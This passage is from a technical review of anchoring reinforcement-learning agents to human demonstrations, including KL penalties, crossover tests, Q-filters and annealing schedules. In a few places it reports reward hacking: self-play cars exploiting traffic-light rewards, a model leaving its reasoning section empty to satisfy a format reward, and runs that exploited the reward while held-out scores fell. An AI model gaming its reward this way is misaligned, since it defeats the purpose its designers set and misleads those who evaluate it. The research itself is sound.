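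The researchers also tested the agent in traffic that reacts, using cars programmed to stay in their lane and keep a safe gap, on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. The 30-minute anchor helped more among the human drivers it was modeled on. It lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in recorded human traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% in rule-driven traffic, where the success rate didn't improve. Neither test put the agent on a real road with real people, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far the results carry over.

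### Objections to anchored driving

Some researchers prefer to train without the anchor. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a driving simulator for self-play without demonstrations, argues that imitation losses tie behavior to the recorded driving and keep self-play from exploring beyond it. It also notes the burden of maintaining a separate reference model. *SPACeR* (2025) had anchored self-play to a large model trained on human traffic, and reported more realistic driving than earlier self-play, with policies about 50 times smaller than the leading imitation models. Maintaining a reference model now looks like a minor burden, since Cornelisse and colleagues used a small clone and trained the whole system in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

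The objection about exploration is harder to dismiss, but the clone didn't limit the agent to its own level. In recorded human traffic, the 30-minute clone succeeded only 37% of the time, while the agent anchored to it succeeded 97% of the time. The penalty still lowered the agent's at-fault collisions even though the agent was performing far better than the clone (though not necessarily better than the human drivers).

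The main alternative is to write the conventions into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that Gigaflow, an earlier self-play driving system, needed nine separately tuned reward terms and deliberate variation in the training conditions. Designers also have to think of every convention in advance. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed Gigaflow's approach, and its cars exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Cars trained with copies of themselves can learn to avoid each other without ever stopping at a stop sign, so self-play alone is unlikely to correct the omission.

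### The partners decide the answer

The choice of test partners can reverse a comparison between a human clone and a self-play agent. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested both in 1,000 busy traffic scenes, using a score out of 100 for safety, arrival and quality of driving. Among cars that had also learned by self-play, an unanchored self-play driver scored 59 and a clone of human driving scored 34. Among recorded human drivers, the self-play driver scored 37 and the clone scored 38. Self-play traffic may be easier to drive in, since two rule-based planners also did better there, but that can't explain why the clone did worse in it.

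For this reason, overtaking is a poor guide to crossover where conventions matter. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Their strongest agents, trained without human data, averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in the human games. Yet people in those games used a convention that the agents had barely learned, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. When people made such plays after a color hint, they failed 61 percentage points less often than Fukushima and Puphal calculated they would if hints had only their literal meaning. For the agents, the difference was only 14 points. The human players came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so ordinary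 players may differ. An agent could still outscore players like these and miss what their hints meant.

A developer who tested Diplomacy agents only against copies of DORA would have seen little value in human data. The contrast was weaker in driving, where the anchor also reduced collisions among copies. Where conventions matter, the crossover may come later with people as partners than with copies, and may not come at all while people's conventions stay the same. Even then, the agent's own moves may need only a weak anchor. Diplodocus played with almost none and used stronger ones to model the other players. If an agent can plan ahead with a model of its partners, its designers may be able to loosen the anchor on its behavior long before they can do without human data.

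The anchor might also be temporary if it is only needed to choose between conventions. Once all the copies in training drive on the right, any car that moves to the left loses reward, so self-play should maintain the convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest fading out the imitation loss because a permanent one could in theory create equilibria that don't exist in the real game, though a fixed weight caused no such trouble in their small games. Fading out the anchor is riskier in Diplomacy, where an unanchored agent began with human habits and lost them. Designers who want to do so there would have to keep testing for crossover with human partners as they lower β.

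## Calculating what an anchor costs a stronger agent

A designer can calculate how a given β will change an agent's behavior and how much reward the agent will give up by assuming that the reward is correct, that the agent knows the value of every action, and that training finds the policy with the best penalized score. No real training run meets these conditions, but the result shows which actions an anchor penalizes heavily and why a stronger agent tends to need more of them.

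### The best policy under a penalty

Let τ(a) be the probability that the reference gives to action a, and r(a) the reward that a leads to. The policy with the highest expected reward minus β · KL is

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(a) · exp( r(a)/β ).

The policy multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. The piKL search in Diplomacy converges to a policy of the same form.

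To see why this policy is the best one, take any other policy π and write out its divergence from π\*. Since log π\*(a) = log τ(a) + r(a)/β − log Z, the terms rearrange to

expected reward of π − β · KL(π‖τ) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The left side is the penalized score. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* has the best score, and any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π\*. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses this result to build a training method. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula in much the same way and traces its history. Statistical physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists had used it for years before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

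The anchored agent can't end up worse than the reference. The reference incurs no penalty, so its penalized score equals its expected reward. The score of π\* is at least as high, and its reward before the penalty is higher still, unless the two policies are identical. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gain in expected reward over the reference is exactly β · [KL(π\*‖τ) + KL(τ‖π\*)].

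There is also a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy without a penalty, b. Since π\* scores at least as well as b once both pay the penalty,

expected reward of b − expected reward of π\* ≤ β · KL(b‖τ).

If b always takes one action, which the reference τ takes with probability p, then KL(b‖τ) is ln(1/p). The anchor therefore lowers expected reward by at most β · ln(1/p). Doubling the penalty weight β doubles this limit, but making the best action ten times rarer under the reference adds only 2.3β.

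### A move that people play once in 10,000 times

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo startled commentators with move 37. Google wrote after the match that, according to its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move. Suppose an agent's reward is its probability of winning, and it has a KL penalty toward a human model that gives the best move in a position the same 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose also that the other moves are all as good as one another.

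If the best move is better than the others by Δ, the odds that the agent plays it are

(1/9,999) · exp(Δ/β).

The odds are even when Δ = β · ln(9,999), or about 9.2β. For a move that raises the probability of winning by 0.05, the results are:

| β | Advantage needed for even odds | How often the agent plays the move | Win probability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.02% | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 1.5% | 0.049 |
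| 0.005 | 0.046 | 69% | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | over 99.9% | less than 0.001 |

At β = 0.1, the agent would pass up a move that turned a nearly certain loss into a nearly certain win about half the time. Reducing β to 0.01 raises the agent's winning chances by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but halving it again, to 0.005, recovers most of the winning chances lost to the anchor. A designer who lowered β only to 0.01 would see almost no improvement and could wrongly conclude that the anchor was harmless.

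The second column also gives the upper limit on the shortfall, since ln(10,000) is about 9.2. At β = 0.005 the limit is 0.046, about three times the actual loss. At β = 0.1 it is 0.92, which is uninformative when only 0.05 is at stake.

These values of β only make sense relative to the size of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the agent's behavior as dividing β by ten. The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus, whose reward was its share of the score, chose most of its own moves with β = 0.0001. At that value, an advantage of about a thousandth of the score would be enough to give the agent even odds of choosing a move that has a one-in-10,000 chance under the anchor.

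AlphaGo itself had no KL penalty, and its search could choose a move with a low starting probability if the move kept looking good. People can find such moves too. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win. A model of human play averages over many players, so anchoring an agent to it also penalizes the best ideas of the best players.

### What a divergence budget buys

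Instead of choosing β, designers can limit the agent's divergence to K nats. Both approaches lead to the same set of best policies, because each limit corresponds to some β. If the reward is between 0 and 1, a limit of K nats allows the mean reward to rise by at most √(K/2). In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves a square-root bound of this kind for any reward whose extreme values are rare enough under the reference, which includes every reward with a fixed minimum and maximum.

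A budget of 0.02 nats therefore allows a rise of at most 0.1, and quadrupling the budget only doubles the limit. From 2 nats upward, the limit is 1 and rules nothing out. The limit is nearly exact when the reference already succeeds about half the time, since 0.02 nats is enough to go from 50% to 60%. It is far too high when the good action is rare. In the Go example, 0.005 nats would let the agent play the best move only about 0.23% of the time, a gain of about 0.0001, while the general limit for that budget is 0.05.

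Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate the best possible reward at each budget before any training, using only answers sampled from the reference and the rewards of those answers. In their tests on summarization and safety, the estimates usually settled within 1,000 answers per question, though more slowly for small β. Estimating how much reward an anchor gives up would therefore take little compute. But 1,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including an answer that the reference gives once in 10,000 times, so the estimate is likely to miss the gains that an anchor most discourages.

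*Best-of-n*, in which the reference writes n answers and a scorer picks the best, gives a sense of how large a nat is. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference is ln(n) − (n−1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for the best of 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula is an upper limit and the true figure can be much lower.

A language model can move far from its anchor in small steps. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token (a word or word fragment), averaged over the answers the model writes. An average of 0.01 nats per token is barely noticeable at any one position, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats. By the usual formula, picking the best of about 60,000 answers produces the same divergence. The penalty would be 0.1 at β = 0.01 and 1 at β = 0.1, which equals the entire reward for a correct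 answer on a 0-to-1 scale.

A sequence of ordinary choices can also be very rare. If an answer depends on 13 choices, each of which the reference makes half the time, the reference produces that combination about once in 8,000 attempts. A model could therefore write answers nearly as unusual as move 37 using only ordinary words.

### Why the price rises with skill

An agent can do slightly better than its demonstrators mainly by being more consistent, avoiding blunders and reliably making good moves that people often make anyway. These improvements add little divergence. Always choosing a move that people choose half the time adds 0.69 nats, compared with 9.2 nats for the one-in-10,000 move. Once the agent has made these improvements, more of those that remain are actions that people rarely take. They add more divergence, but there is no reason to expect them to earn more reward, so with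 a fixed β the agent gives up more and more of them.

The same holds for whole tasks. To succeed every time at a task the reference completes with probability p, an agent has to diverge from the reference by at least ln(1/p) nats. That is about 0.7 nats if the reference succeeds half the time and 2.3 if it succeeds a tenth of the time.

This is only a tendency. An agent could become superhuman through consistency alone if people know what to do but often fail to do it. Whether an anchor greatly reduces an agent's performance depends on how much of the agent's advantage comes from actions people rarely take, which researchers have to measure.

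### How far trained language models move

The most detailed measurements come from language models trained to solve math problems. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions improved by reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and DAPO. They had the trained models answer problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition. At each token, they measured the difference between the trained and base models' probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds 0.69.

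More than 98% of SimpleRL's positions and more than 83% of DAPO's showed almost no change from the base model. DAPO trained without a KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why most of its positions barely changed.

Meng and colleagues had the base model write answers, but substituted the trained model's token where the two diverged. On the 2024 problems, about 38 changed tokens per answer were enough to raise accuracy from 8% to SimpleRL's level of about 25%. Reaching DAPO's level of about 45% took around 280. The stronger model had thus moved further from the base, as expected if greater skill requires more divergence, but the two trained models also differed in training data and method. Cleaner evidence comes from a single DAPO run on a smaller model, in which divergence from the base rose throughout training, and rose fastest at the positions that changed most.

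However, few of these changes resembled move 37. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) studied four pairs of base and trained models. Training changed the preferred token at 1% to 4% of positions, and the new token had ranked about second in the base model on average. It ranked outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of positions. In the DAPO model, about 5% of the preferred tokens at strongly changed positions had a probability below 1% under the base model. In SimpleRL, almost none did.

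Changes to so few tokens can still add up to a large divergence. Suppose the base model gave each of SimpleRL's 38 tokens a probability of 20% and the trained model always chose them. The divergence would be 38 · ln(5), or about 61 nats per answer. Yet an ideal policy could raise accuracy from 8% to 25% with an average divergence of about 0.13 nats by making the base model's correct answers more frequent. The 61 nats are a rough illustration, but the gap would still be wide if the true figure were ten times smaller.

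Some of the extra movement is probably a change of style. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recovered 90.5% of a smaller model's improvement by substituting the trained model's token at about 4% of positions. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about 75% of the substituted tokens that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. Such changes can still affect performance, though. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the improvement. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) likewise found that trained models diverged most from their bases at the opening, and much less later.

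Zhang and colleagues also gave both models up to 256 attempts at each problem. The trained model solved about twice as many problems as the base model with one attempt each, but both solved about 61% with 256. For a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts, succeeding every time takes 5.5 nats, well below the figure for move 37.

These results suggest that an anchor needn't limit such models much, as long as the penalty is small enough for the changes to add up over a long answer. They are weak evidence about agents far better than people, since even the DAPO model got more than half of the 2024 AIME problems wrong. The training method also affects how far a model moves. On problems that the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts, *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that a standard method, GRPO, kept the model close to the base at most positions, while a method designed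 to encourage exploration changed it at far more of them.

Another reason for caution is that reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model tries. Akgül and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that common training methods help only when the base model already succeeds some of the time. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem at each training step, which gives about a 0.08% chance of including a one-in-10,000 answer. Rare tokens may therefore be scarce in trained models because training seldom sampled the answers that use them, not because those answers wouldn't have helped.

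### What the calculation leaves out

Real training usually misses the best penalized policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three widely used methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, with the best possible reward at each divergence. Even after an extensive search for good settings, all three fell well short. Best-of-n came close to the ideal, but needed almost 10,000 answers per question at the highest divergences. An agent can therefore pay for a large divergence and get little for it. The guarantee that it will do no worse than the reference also weakens. It still holds if training brings the agent closer to π\* than the reference was, as measured by KL(π‖π\*) and KL(τ‖π\*), but an agent that moves in the wrong direction has no such protection. (Training can also stall under a fixed reference, a problem that designers may be able to solve by moving the reference.)

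Errors in the critic are more dangerous at low β, because the formula multiplies an action's odds by exp(value/β) and so amplifies mistakes about value as much as real advantages. If a critic wrongly rates a blunder 0.05 above every other move, and people make this blunder once in 10,000 times, the agent would make it 0.02% of the time at β = 0.1 but 69% of the time at β = 0.005. The setting that lets the agent find move 37 therefore also lets it make an equally rare blunder that the critic overrates. The same arithmetic applies to errors in the reward, which is why a divergence limit can also serve as a safety measure.

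Staying near the reference may also keep the critic accurate. Cho and colleagues consider a critic that was accurate in the situations the original robot policy visited. They show that, under certain assumptions, its average error in the situations the agent visits exceeds its average error in the original ones by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the allowed divergence. A calculation that treats the values as known omits this benefit.

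Exploration is missing for the same reason. An agent has to try actions to learn how much reward they bring, and it loses reward while it learns. Researchers call the total loss, compared with the best policy, *regret*. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies this problem for an agent that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions. It points out that an algorithm with very low regret on the penalized objective may still do poorly on the reward alone. An agent can quickly learn to behave almost optimally for its β without finding out whether a rare action earns more reward.

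But an anchor can also be valuable because it helps an agent explore. AlphaStar's penalty did this, and the agent was much weaker without it. In the calculation, removing the penalty never lowers the agent's expected reward, but the shortfall formula compares an anchored agent with the best possible policy, which an agent without an anchor may never find. The formula therefore can't replace a test for crossover.

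## Detecting when the anchor has started to hurt

No formula can determine whether an agent has passed crossover, the point where the anchor starts to hurt it. A match against the demonstrators shows only whether the agent has overtaken them. To measure crossover itself, a developer can train copies of the same agent with and without the anchor and compare them. Comparing actions in single situations or reading the training logs takes fewer resources, but the results are easier to misread.

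### Playing against the demonstrators

Even overtaking takes more games to establish than one might expect. Suppose an agent truly wins 55% of its games against people. To have an 80% chance of telling this from an even match, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs

n = [ (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5) ]²,

or about 780 games. Larger advantages are easier to detect. About 190 games are enough if the agent wins 60% of the time, and 47 if it wins 70%, but an agent that wins 52% would need about 4,900. The Generals.io agent's 189–67 record against one top player leaves no doubt. Its 32–18 record against the other is less secure, since two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided in about 6% of 50-game matches.

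### Forking the run

To measure crossover, the developer can save the agent at one point in training and continue from there with several copies. One copy keeps the same β, another uses half of it, and a third uses zero. The copies should all start with the same critic, stored experience and optimizer state, because differences in these could also affect the results. Each copy receives the same amount of further training, and the developer repeats each setting with several random seeds. If the copies with a weaker anchor then score higher on the measure that matters, the agent has passed crossover.

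Training a separate agent without an anchor from the beginning answers a different question. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a language model learning to write database queries stopped improving early when it trained with no KL penalty at all. The same model continued to improve under a small penalty that the researchers lowered at step 40 and removed at step 80. The early failure therefore didn't mean that the model would still need the penalty later. (Since no run kept the penalty throughout, the experiment doesn't show that removing it helped, either.)

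A fork produces two results worth comparing, the early dip in performance and the final level. In their robot-control experiments, Cho and colleagues measured the dip as the drop from the starting success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps, and the final level as the average over the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps. The setting with the smallest dip can differ from the one with the highest final level. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) reports that adding a cloning term removed the initial drop but could limit final performance. A developer may accept a deep dip in simulation for a higher final level, but on a real robot, poor performance during the dip could break equipment.

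A copy tested while its performance is dipping will look like a failure. Across 24 fine-tuning runs in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents took a median of 12,000 steps to return to their starting level, and all returned within 38,000. An early advantage can be just as misleading. *APO* (2025) compares versions of a model trained to reason about images with and without a KL penalty. For most of training, the version without the penalty did better on a visual math benchmark, but its score then began to fall while the penalized version's kept rising. The penalized version was also consistently better on general benchmarks, so the comparison depended on the choice of test as well as the timing.

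Predicting the dip without running the copies would save a lot of computing, but Cho and colleagues found that measures based on the critic didn't reliably predict an early collapse. They also tried penalizing changes in the critic, which slowed the changes but didn't prevent the collapse.

The developer should also test intermediate values of β. In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated drones played against opponents from an earlier stage of training. With a penalty weight of 0.01 their performance soon collapsed, and with no penalty they won hardly any games, but with 0.0001 they won more than half. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Halving β can also be too small a change to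 matter. In the Go example, even reducing it tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, hardly affected how often the agent won. If the half-strength copy looks the same as the original and the copy with no anchor collapses, the next step is to try a tenth and a hundredth of the original weight.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. Suppose the developer trains five copies at each setting, and their final success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two settings is then 5 · √(2/5), or about 3.2 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be due to chance. Because all the copies come from one checkpoint, even a clear result applies only to that agent at that stage of training. Another training run may reach crossover earlier or later.

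Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, came close to a fork test by switching off a cloning loss at different times during one million steps of practice. On a task in which a simulated robot arm handled two cubes, the final success rates were:

| Cloning loss switched off | Final success |
|---|---|
| At the start of practice | 85% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% |
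| After 800,000 steps | 61% |
| Never | 40% |

The agent's performance still collapsed with the weight of the loss set anywhere from a tenth to ten times its usual value, so a fork that only halved the weight would not have shown the benefit of removing the loss.

But this experiment didn't remove the original anchor. The researchers had discarded the recordings before practice began, so during practice the cloning loss trained the model of the recorded behavior to copy the agent's own recent actions instead. Switching off the loss froze that model, and the agent kept relying on it. In one of the methods they tested, cutting the agent's link to the frozen model reduced its success to zero. A developer whose system has several anchors should therefore test each one in a separate fork.

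### Comparing actions one situation at a time

An agent may be better than people at grasping a block and worse at placing it. A single β can then be too high in one situation and too low in another. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, dealt with this by letting the critic decide where to imitate. They trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. An ordinary cloning loss would have kept pulling the arm back to those demonstrations, including the dropped blocks. Their *Q-filter* applies the loss only where the critic rates the demonstrated action above the agent's own:

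loss = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² · [1 if Q(s,a) > Q(s,π(s)), otherwise 0].

Here, *a* is the demonstrated action in situation *s*, π(*s*) is the action the agent would take, and Q is the critic's estimate. As the agent improves, Q is higher for its own action than for the demonstrated one in more situations, and the anchor disappears in those situations without a schedule.

When rewarded only for a finished stack, the arm succeeded 99% of the time with three blocks. Cloning alone reached 1%, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded. The filter helped the arm learn to stack three blocks faster, but it gave mixed results on taller stacks. Nair and colleagues suggest that the more detailed reward they used for tall stacks made the agent less dependent on the demonstrations, and so less affected by flaws in them.

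Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, used the critic to choose the action itself. A fixed imitation policy and the learning agent each propose an action, and the robot carries out the one that the critic rates higher. The critic's own training assumes that the robot will keep choosing this way:

target for Q(s,a) = r + γ · max( Q(s′, imitation action), Q(s′, agent's action) ),

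where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. The balance between imitation and practice therefore shifts by itself as the agent and the critic improve.

After 30,000 steps of practice hanging a cloth on a hook, a real robot trained this way succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. The imitation policy alone succeeded in 13, and an agent trained with a weighted cloning loss in 7. Twenty trials are too few to establish that 17 is a real improvement over 13, but the difference between 17 and 7 is convincing. In a block-lifting task, the researchers placed the block at the edge of the camera's view, where the demonstrators had never put it. The imitation policy failed every time, while the trained agent succeeded 95% of the time.

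The Q-filter is still in use. *X-RIC* (2026) applies it to demonstrations that a language model generated for controlling a radio network. Its main weakness is that it treats a slight, uncertain preference in the same way as a strong one. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, trained several critics and weighted each demonstrated action by the probability that it was better than the agent's:

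weight = Φ( (Q_demo − Q_agent) / √(σ²_demo + σ²_agent) ),

where the Q values are averages over the critics, the σ values measure how much the critics disagree, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the demonstrated action leads by 0.05 and both σ values are 0.1, the weight is about 0.64. If both are 0.01, it is over 0.999. The Q-filter would give full weight in either case. On a two-block stacking task, this method reached 84% success, and a variant that also took account of the size of the advantage reached 92%, compared with 5% for the Q-filter and 14% for a Q-filter that averaged several critics. The advantage was much smaller elsewhere, and in turning a block with a robot hand, the averaged Q-filter did about as well as the new methods.

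*APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can't depart from human data. The researchers recorded about 30,000 steps of a person driving in a simple racing game. One agent could act only through a fixed model of that driving, and it barely improved on the person's average score. An agent trained without the recordings reached the best scores after about 250,000 steps. An agent with a Q-filter reached them after about 100,000, and the paper's own method took about 30,000. That method keeps one driver based on the human data and one free of it, and uses their estimated values to choose between them at each moment.

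When Rietz and colleagues trained a separate network to choose between the two drivers, it came to rely on the human-based one, which was better at first. The other driver then got too little practice to overtake it. Sharing each driver's experience with the other and comparing their values directly avoided this problem.

A similar rule has worked on a real robot. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) trained an arm to plug in a USB connector, with a person stepping in to correct it. At each step, they trained the arm to imitate either its own action or a recorded one, whichever the critic rated higher. The arm reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while an established method took about five hours to reach its best result. Wang and Wang also changed how they trained the critic, so the choice rule may not account for the whole difference.

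They propose tracking how often the agent's action wins, but haven't yet reported the figures. The win rate would be a useful gauge for developers. If recorded actions win 60% of comparisons early in training and 5% later, the agent has little left to learn from the recordings, at least by the critic's estimate.

For language models, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) relaxed the penalty at tokens where the pretrained model was uncertain. On an arithmetic task with seven-digit numbers, a model trained this way did much better than one trained with a standard penalty. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right answer at two critical tokens often fell back to its starting value.

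Comparing single actions can still miss how an anchor helps an agent learn. An ordinary critic estimates what will happen if the agent follows its own policy after the action. If AlphaStar had used a Q-filter, the critic might have rated building aircraft as a poor choice while the agent was still flying them badly. The filter would then have switched off the anchor for that choice, even though the anchor was preserving a useful strategy. Hu and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because its critic estimates outcomes with the imitation policy still available at later steps. Neither method can detect the value of a human convention that the reward doesn't measure.

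### Warning signs in the training logs

Most training runs already record the reward, the divergence from the reference and the size of each update. *Scaling Up RL* treats a penalty that dominates the loss, with shrinking updates, as a sign that the reference needs replacing. But a run that has simply converged looks much the same, because the gradients of the reward and the penalty cancel out at the best policy for a given β, so the updates shrink there too.

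A developer can learn more by computing the gradients of the reward and penalty terms separately, averaged over many batches. Each gradient is the change to the network's weights that would improve that term fastest. If the reward's gradient is still large and the penalty's gradient opposes it, a lower β would let the agent earn more measured reward. If the reward's gradient is close to zero, the anchor probably isn't stopping the agent, although it may still be keeping the agent from finding better actions elsewhere.

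Another warning sign is divergence that falls while scores stall, as happened to a math model in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) when training continued with a β of 0.001. This pattern suggests that the penalty is undoing changes that had helped the agent improve. The divergence can also fall harmlessly, if the agent is only dropping stylistic changes that never affected its score.

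When the reward and the divergence both rise while scores on held-out tests fall, the agent usually needs a stronger anchor. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which this happened, typically between steps 100 and 300. It attributes the pattern to the model exploiting the reward, and recommends raising β or stopping earlier. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the weak anchor was helping.

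Logs can't measure crossover, because they record only what happened at the β the developer chose. They mainly help show when a fork is worth running.

### False alarms

Sometimes an anchor does hurt, but not because the agent has outgrown the demonstrators. A badly fitted reference can hold back an agent that is still weak, as with the overconfident clones that Rudner and colleagues found in robot control. For each situation, these clones predict an average action, μ₀, and a spread around it, σ₀, which shrinks almost to zero far from the demonstrations. If the agent's average action is μ and it has the same spread as the clone, the penalty before multiplying by β is

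KL = (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²).

When the two average actions differ by 0.1, this is 0.5 nats at a spread of 0.1 and 50 nats at a spread of 0.01. The gradient grows just as fast.

To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the clone's average actions at a level that earned 60% of the best possible score and changed only its variance, σ₀². As they reduced the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the agent learned poorly or its performance collapsed. A fork without this anchor would probably have performed better. The developer might then have discarded demonstrations that were still useful, when the fault was in the model fitted to them.

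Setting a minimum spread isn't enough, since an overconfident clone would still pull the agent toward poor actions. Averaging several neural networks didn't fully solve the problem either. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain the further a situation is from the recorded ones. On a door-opening task, they compared references that had the same average actions and differed only in how they estimated their spread. Agents trained with the neural-network estimates reached at most 20% success and then got worse, while those trained with the Gaussian process reached nearly 100%. On one locomotion task, the Gaussian process slowed training from about 12 to 47 seconds per round with 15,000 recorded steps, but it worked as well with a single demonstration of 1,000 steps, which took 16 seconds per round. Before loosening an anchor, a developer should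 check where the penalty is largest. If it is mostly in situations far from the recordings, the reference needs refitting first.

The critic can also raise a false alarm by overrating an action that the agent has hardly tried, which can make a Q-filter switch off good demonstrations too early. Wang and Wang limit this risk by comparing only the agent's current action with a recorded one, instead of searching for the action with the highest estimated value. Hu and colleagues warn that the critic may also underrate the best action at first, in which case a rule that always takes the higher-rated proposal may never try that action, and so never correct the estimate. They suggest sometimes choosing the lower-rated proposal, and *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same remedy. In a simulator, a developer can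 check the critic by restarting from the same situation many times, trying each action and comparing the resulting rewards.

A copy with a weaker anchor may also score higher because it exploits a flaw in the reward. In the visual-spatial experiments, a model satisfied a rule about the format of its answers while leaving its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers contained more empty sections. The developer should therefore judge a copy by a measure that was not used in training. Weakening the anchor can still show a gain on such a measure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a separate "gold" reward as its judge, and lowering β during training gave better results than keeping it fixed.

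Finally, a higher average can hide situations in which people are still better. After a first stage of training without a KL penalty, the model in *MM-Eureka* (2025) had improved overall, but its score on one set of geometry problems had fallen from 74.0 to 56.7. Rarer failures are harder to detect. Suppose that loosening the anchor raises success by two percentage points in 99% of situations and lowers it from 90% to 50% in the rest. The average still rises by about 1.6 points, and a test of 1,000 random episodes would include only about ten of the situations that got worse. The developer therefore has to collect such cases deliberately, and a good place to look is where the critic still scores the human action higher than the agent's.

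## Weakening the anchor over time in robot learning

When an anchor starts to hurt, the obvious remedy is to loosen it. Many robotics researchers plan for this before practice begins. They start with a strong anchor and lower the penalty weight as the agent learns, which they call *annealing*.

*XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) traces the early danger to the critic, which has random weights when the cloned policy starts practicing. The clone may be very good at the task, but this critic doesn't score it highest. Training pushes the agent toward whatever the critic scores highest, so the agent unlearns the cloned behavior before the critic has learned its value. Many algorithms then need millions of steps to get back to the clone's level. A strong penalty keeps the agent close to the cloned policy while the critic improves.

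Later in training, the critic can recognize actions that are better than the demonstrated ones, but a constant penalty still makes the agent pass up some of them. Robot demonstrations can also be easy to improve on. *RL-100* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) points out that controlling a robot remotely adds delay and encourages slow, cautious movements, which a clone then copies.

### The first schedules

The robot-hand method of 2017, known as demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG), already had a schedule. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, the weight on the demonstrated actions after k updates is

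weight = 0.1 · 0.95ᵏ · (largest current advantage),

where an action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. The factor 0.95ᵏ halves about every 13.5 updates. The simulated hands reached 90% success after 30 to 55 updates, by which time this factor had fallen to between 6% and 21% of its starting value. The last factor keeps the imitation term in proportion to the reward signal, so the weight also depends partly on how the agent is doing.

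With demonstrations, the hand learned to move an object to a target in the equivalent of 5.8 hours of robot time. Without them it took 98 hours, even with a more detailed, hand-designed reward. The researchers report that the results were not very sensitive to the values 0.1 and 0.95. But their experiments compared DAPG with other methods, not with a constant-weight version, so they don't show that fading the term helped.

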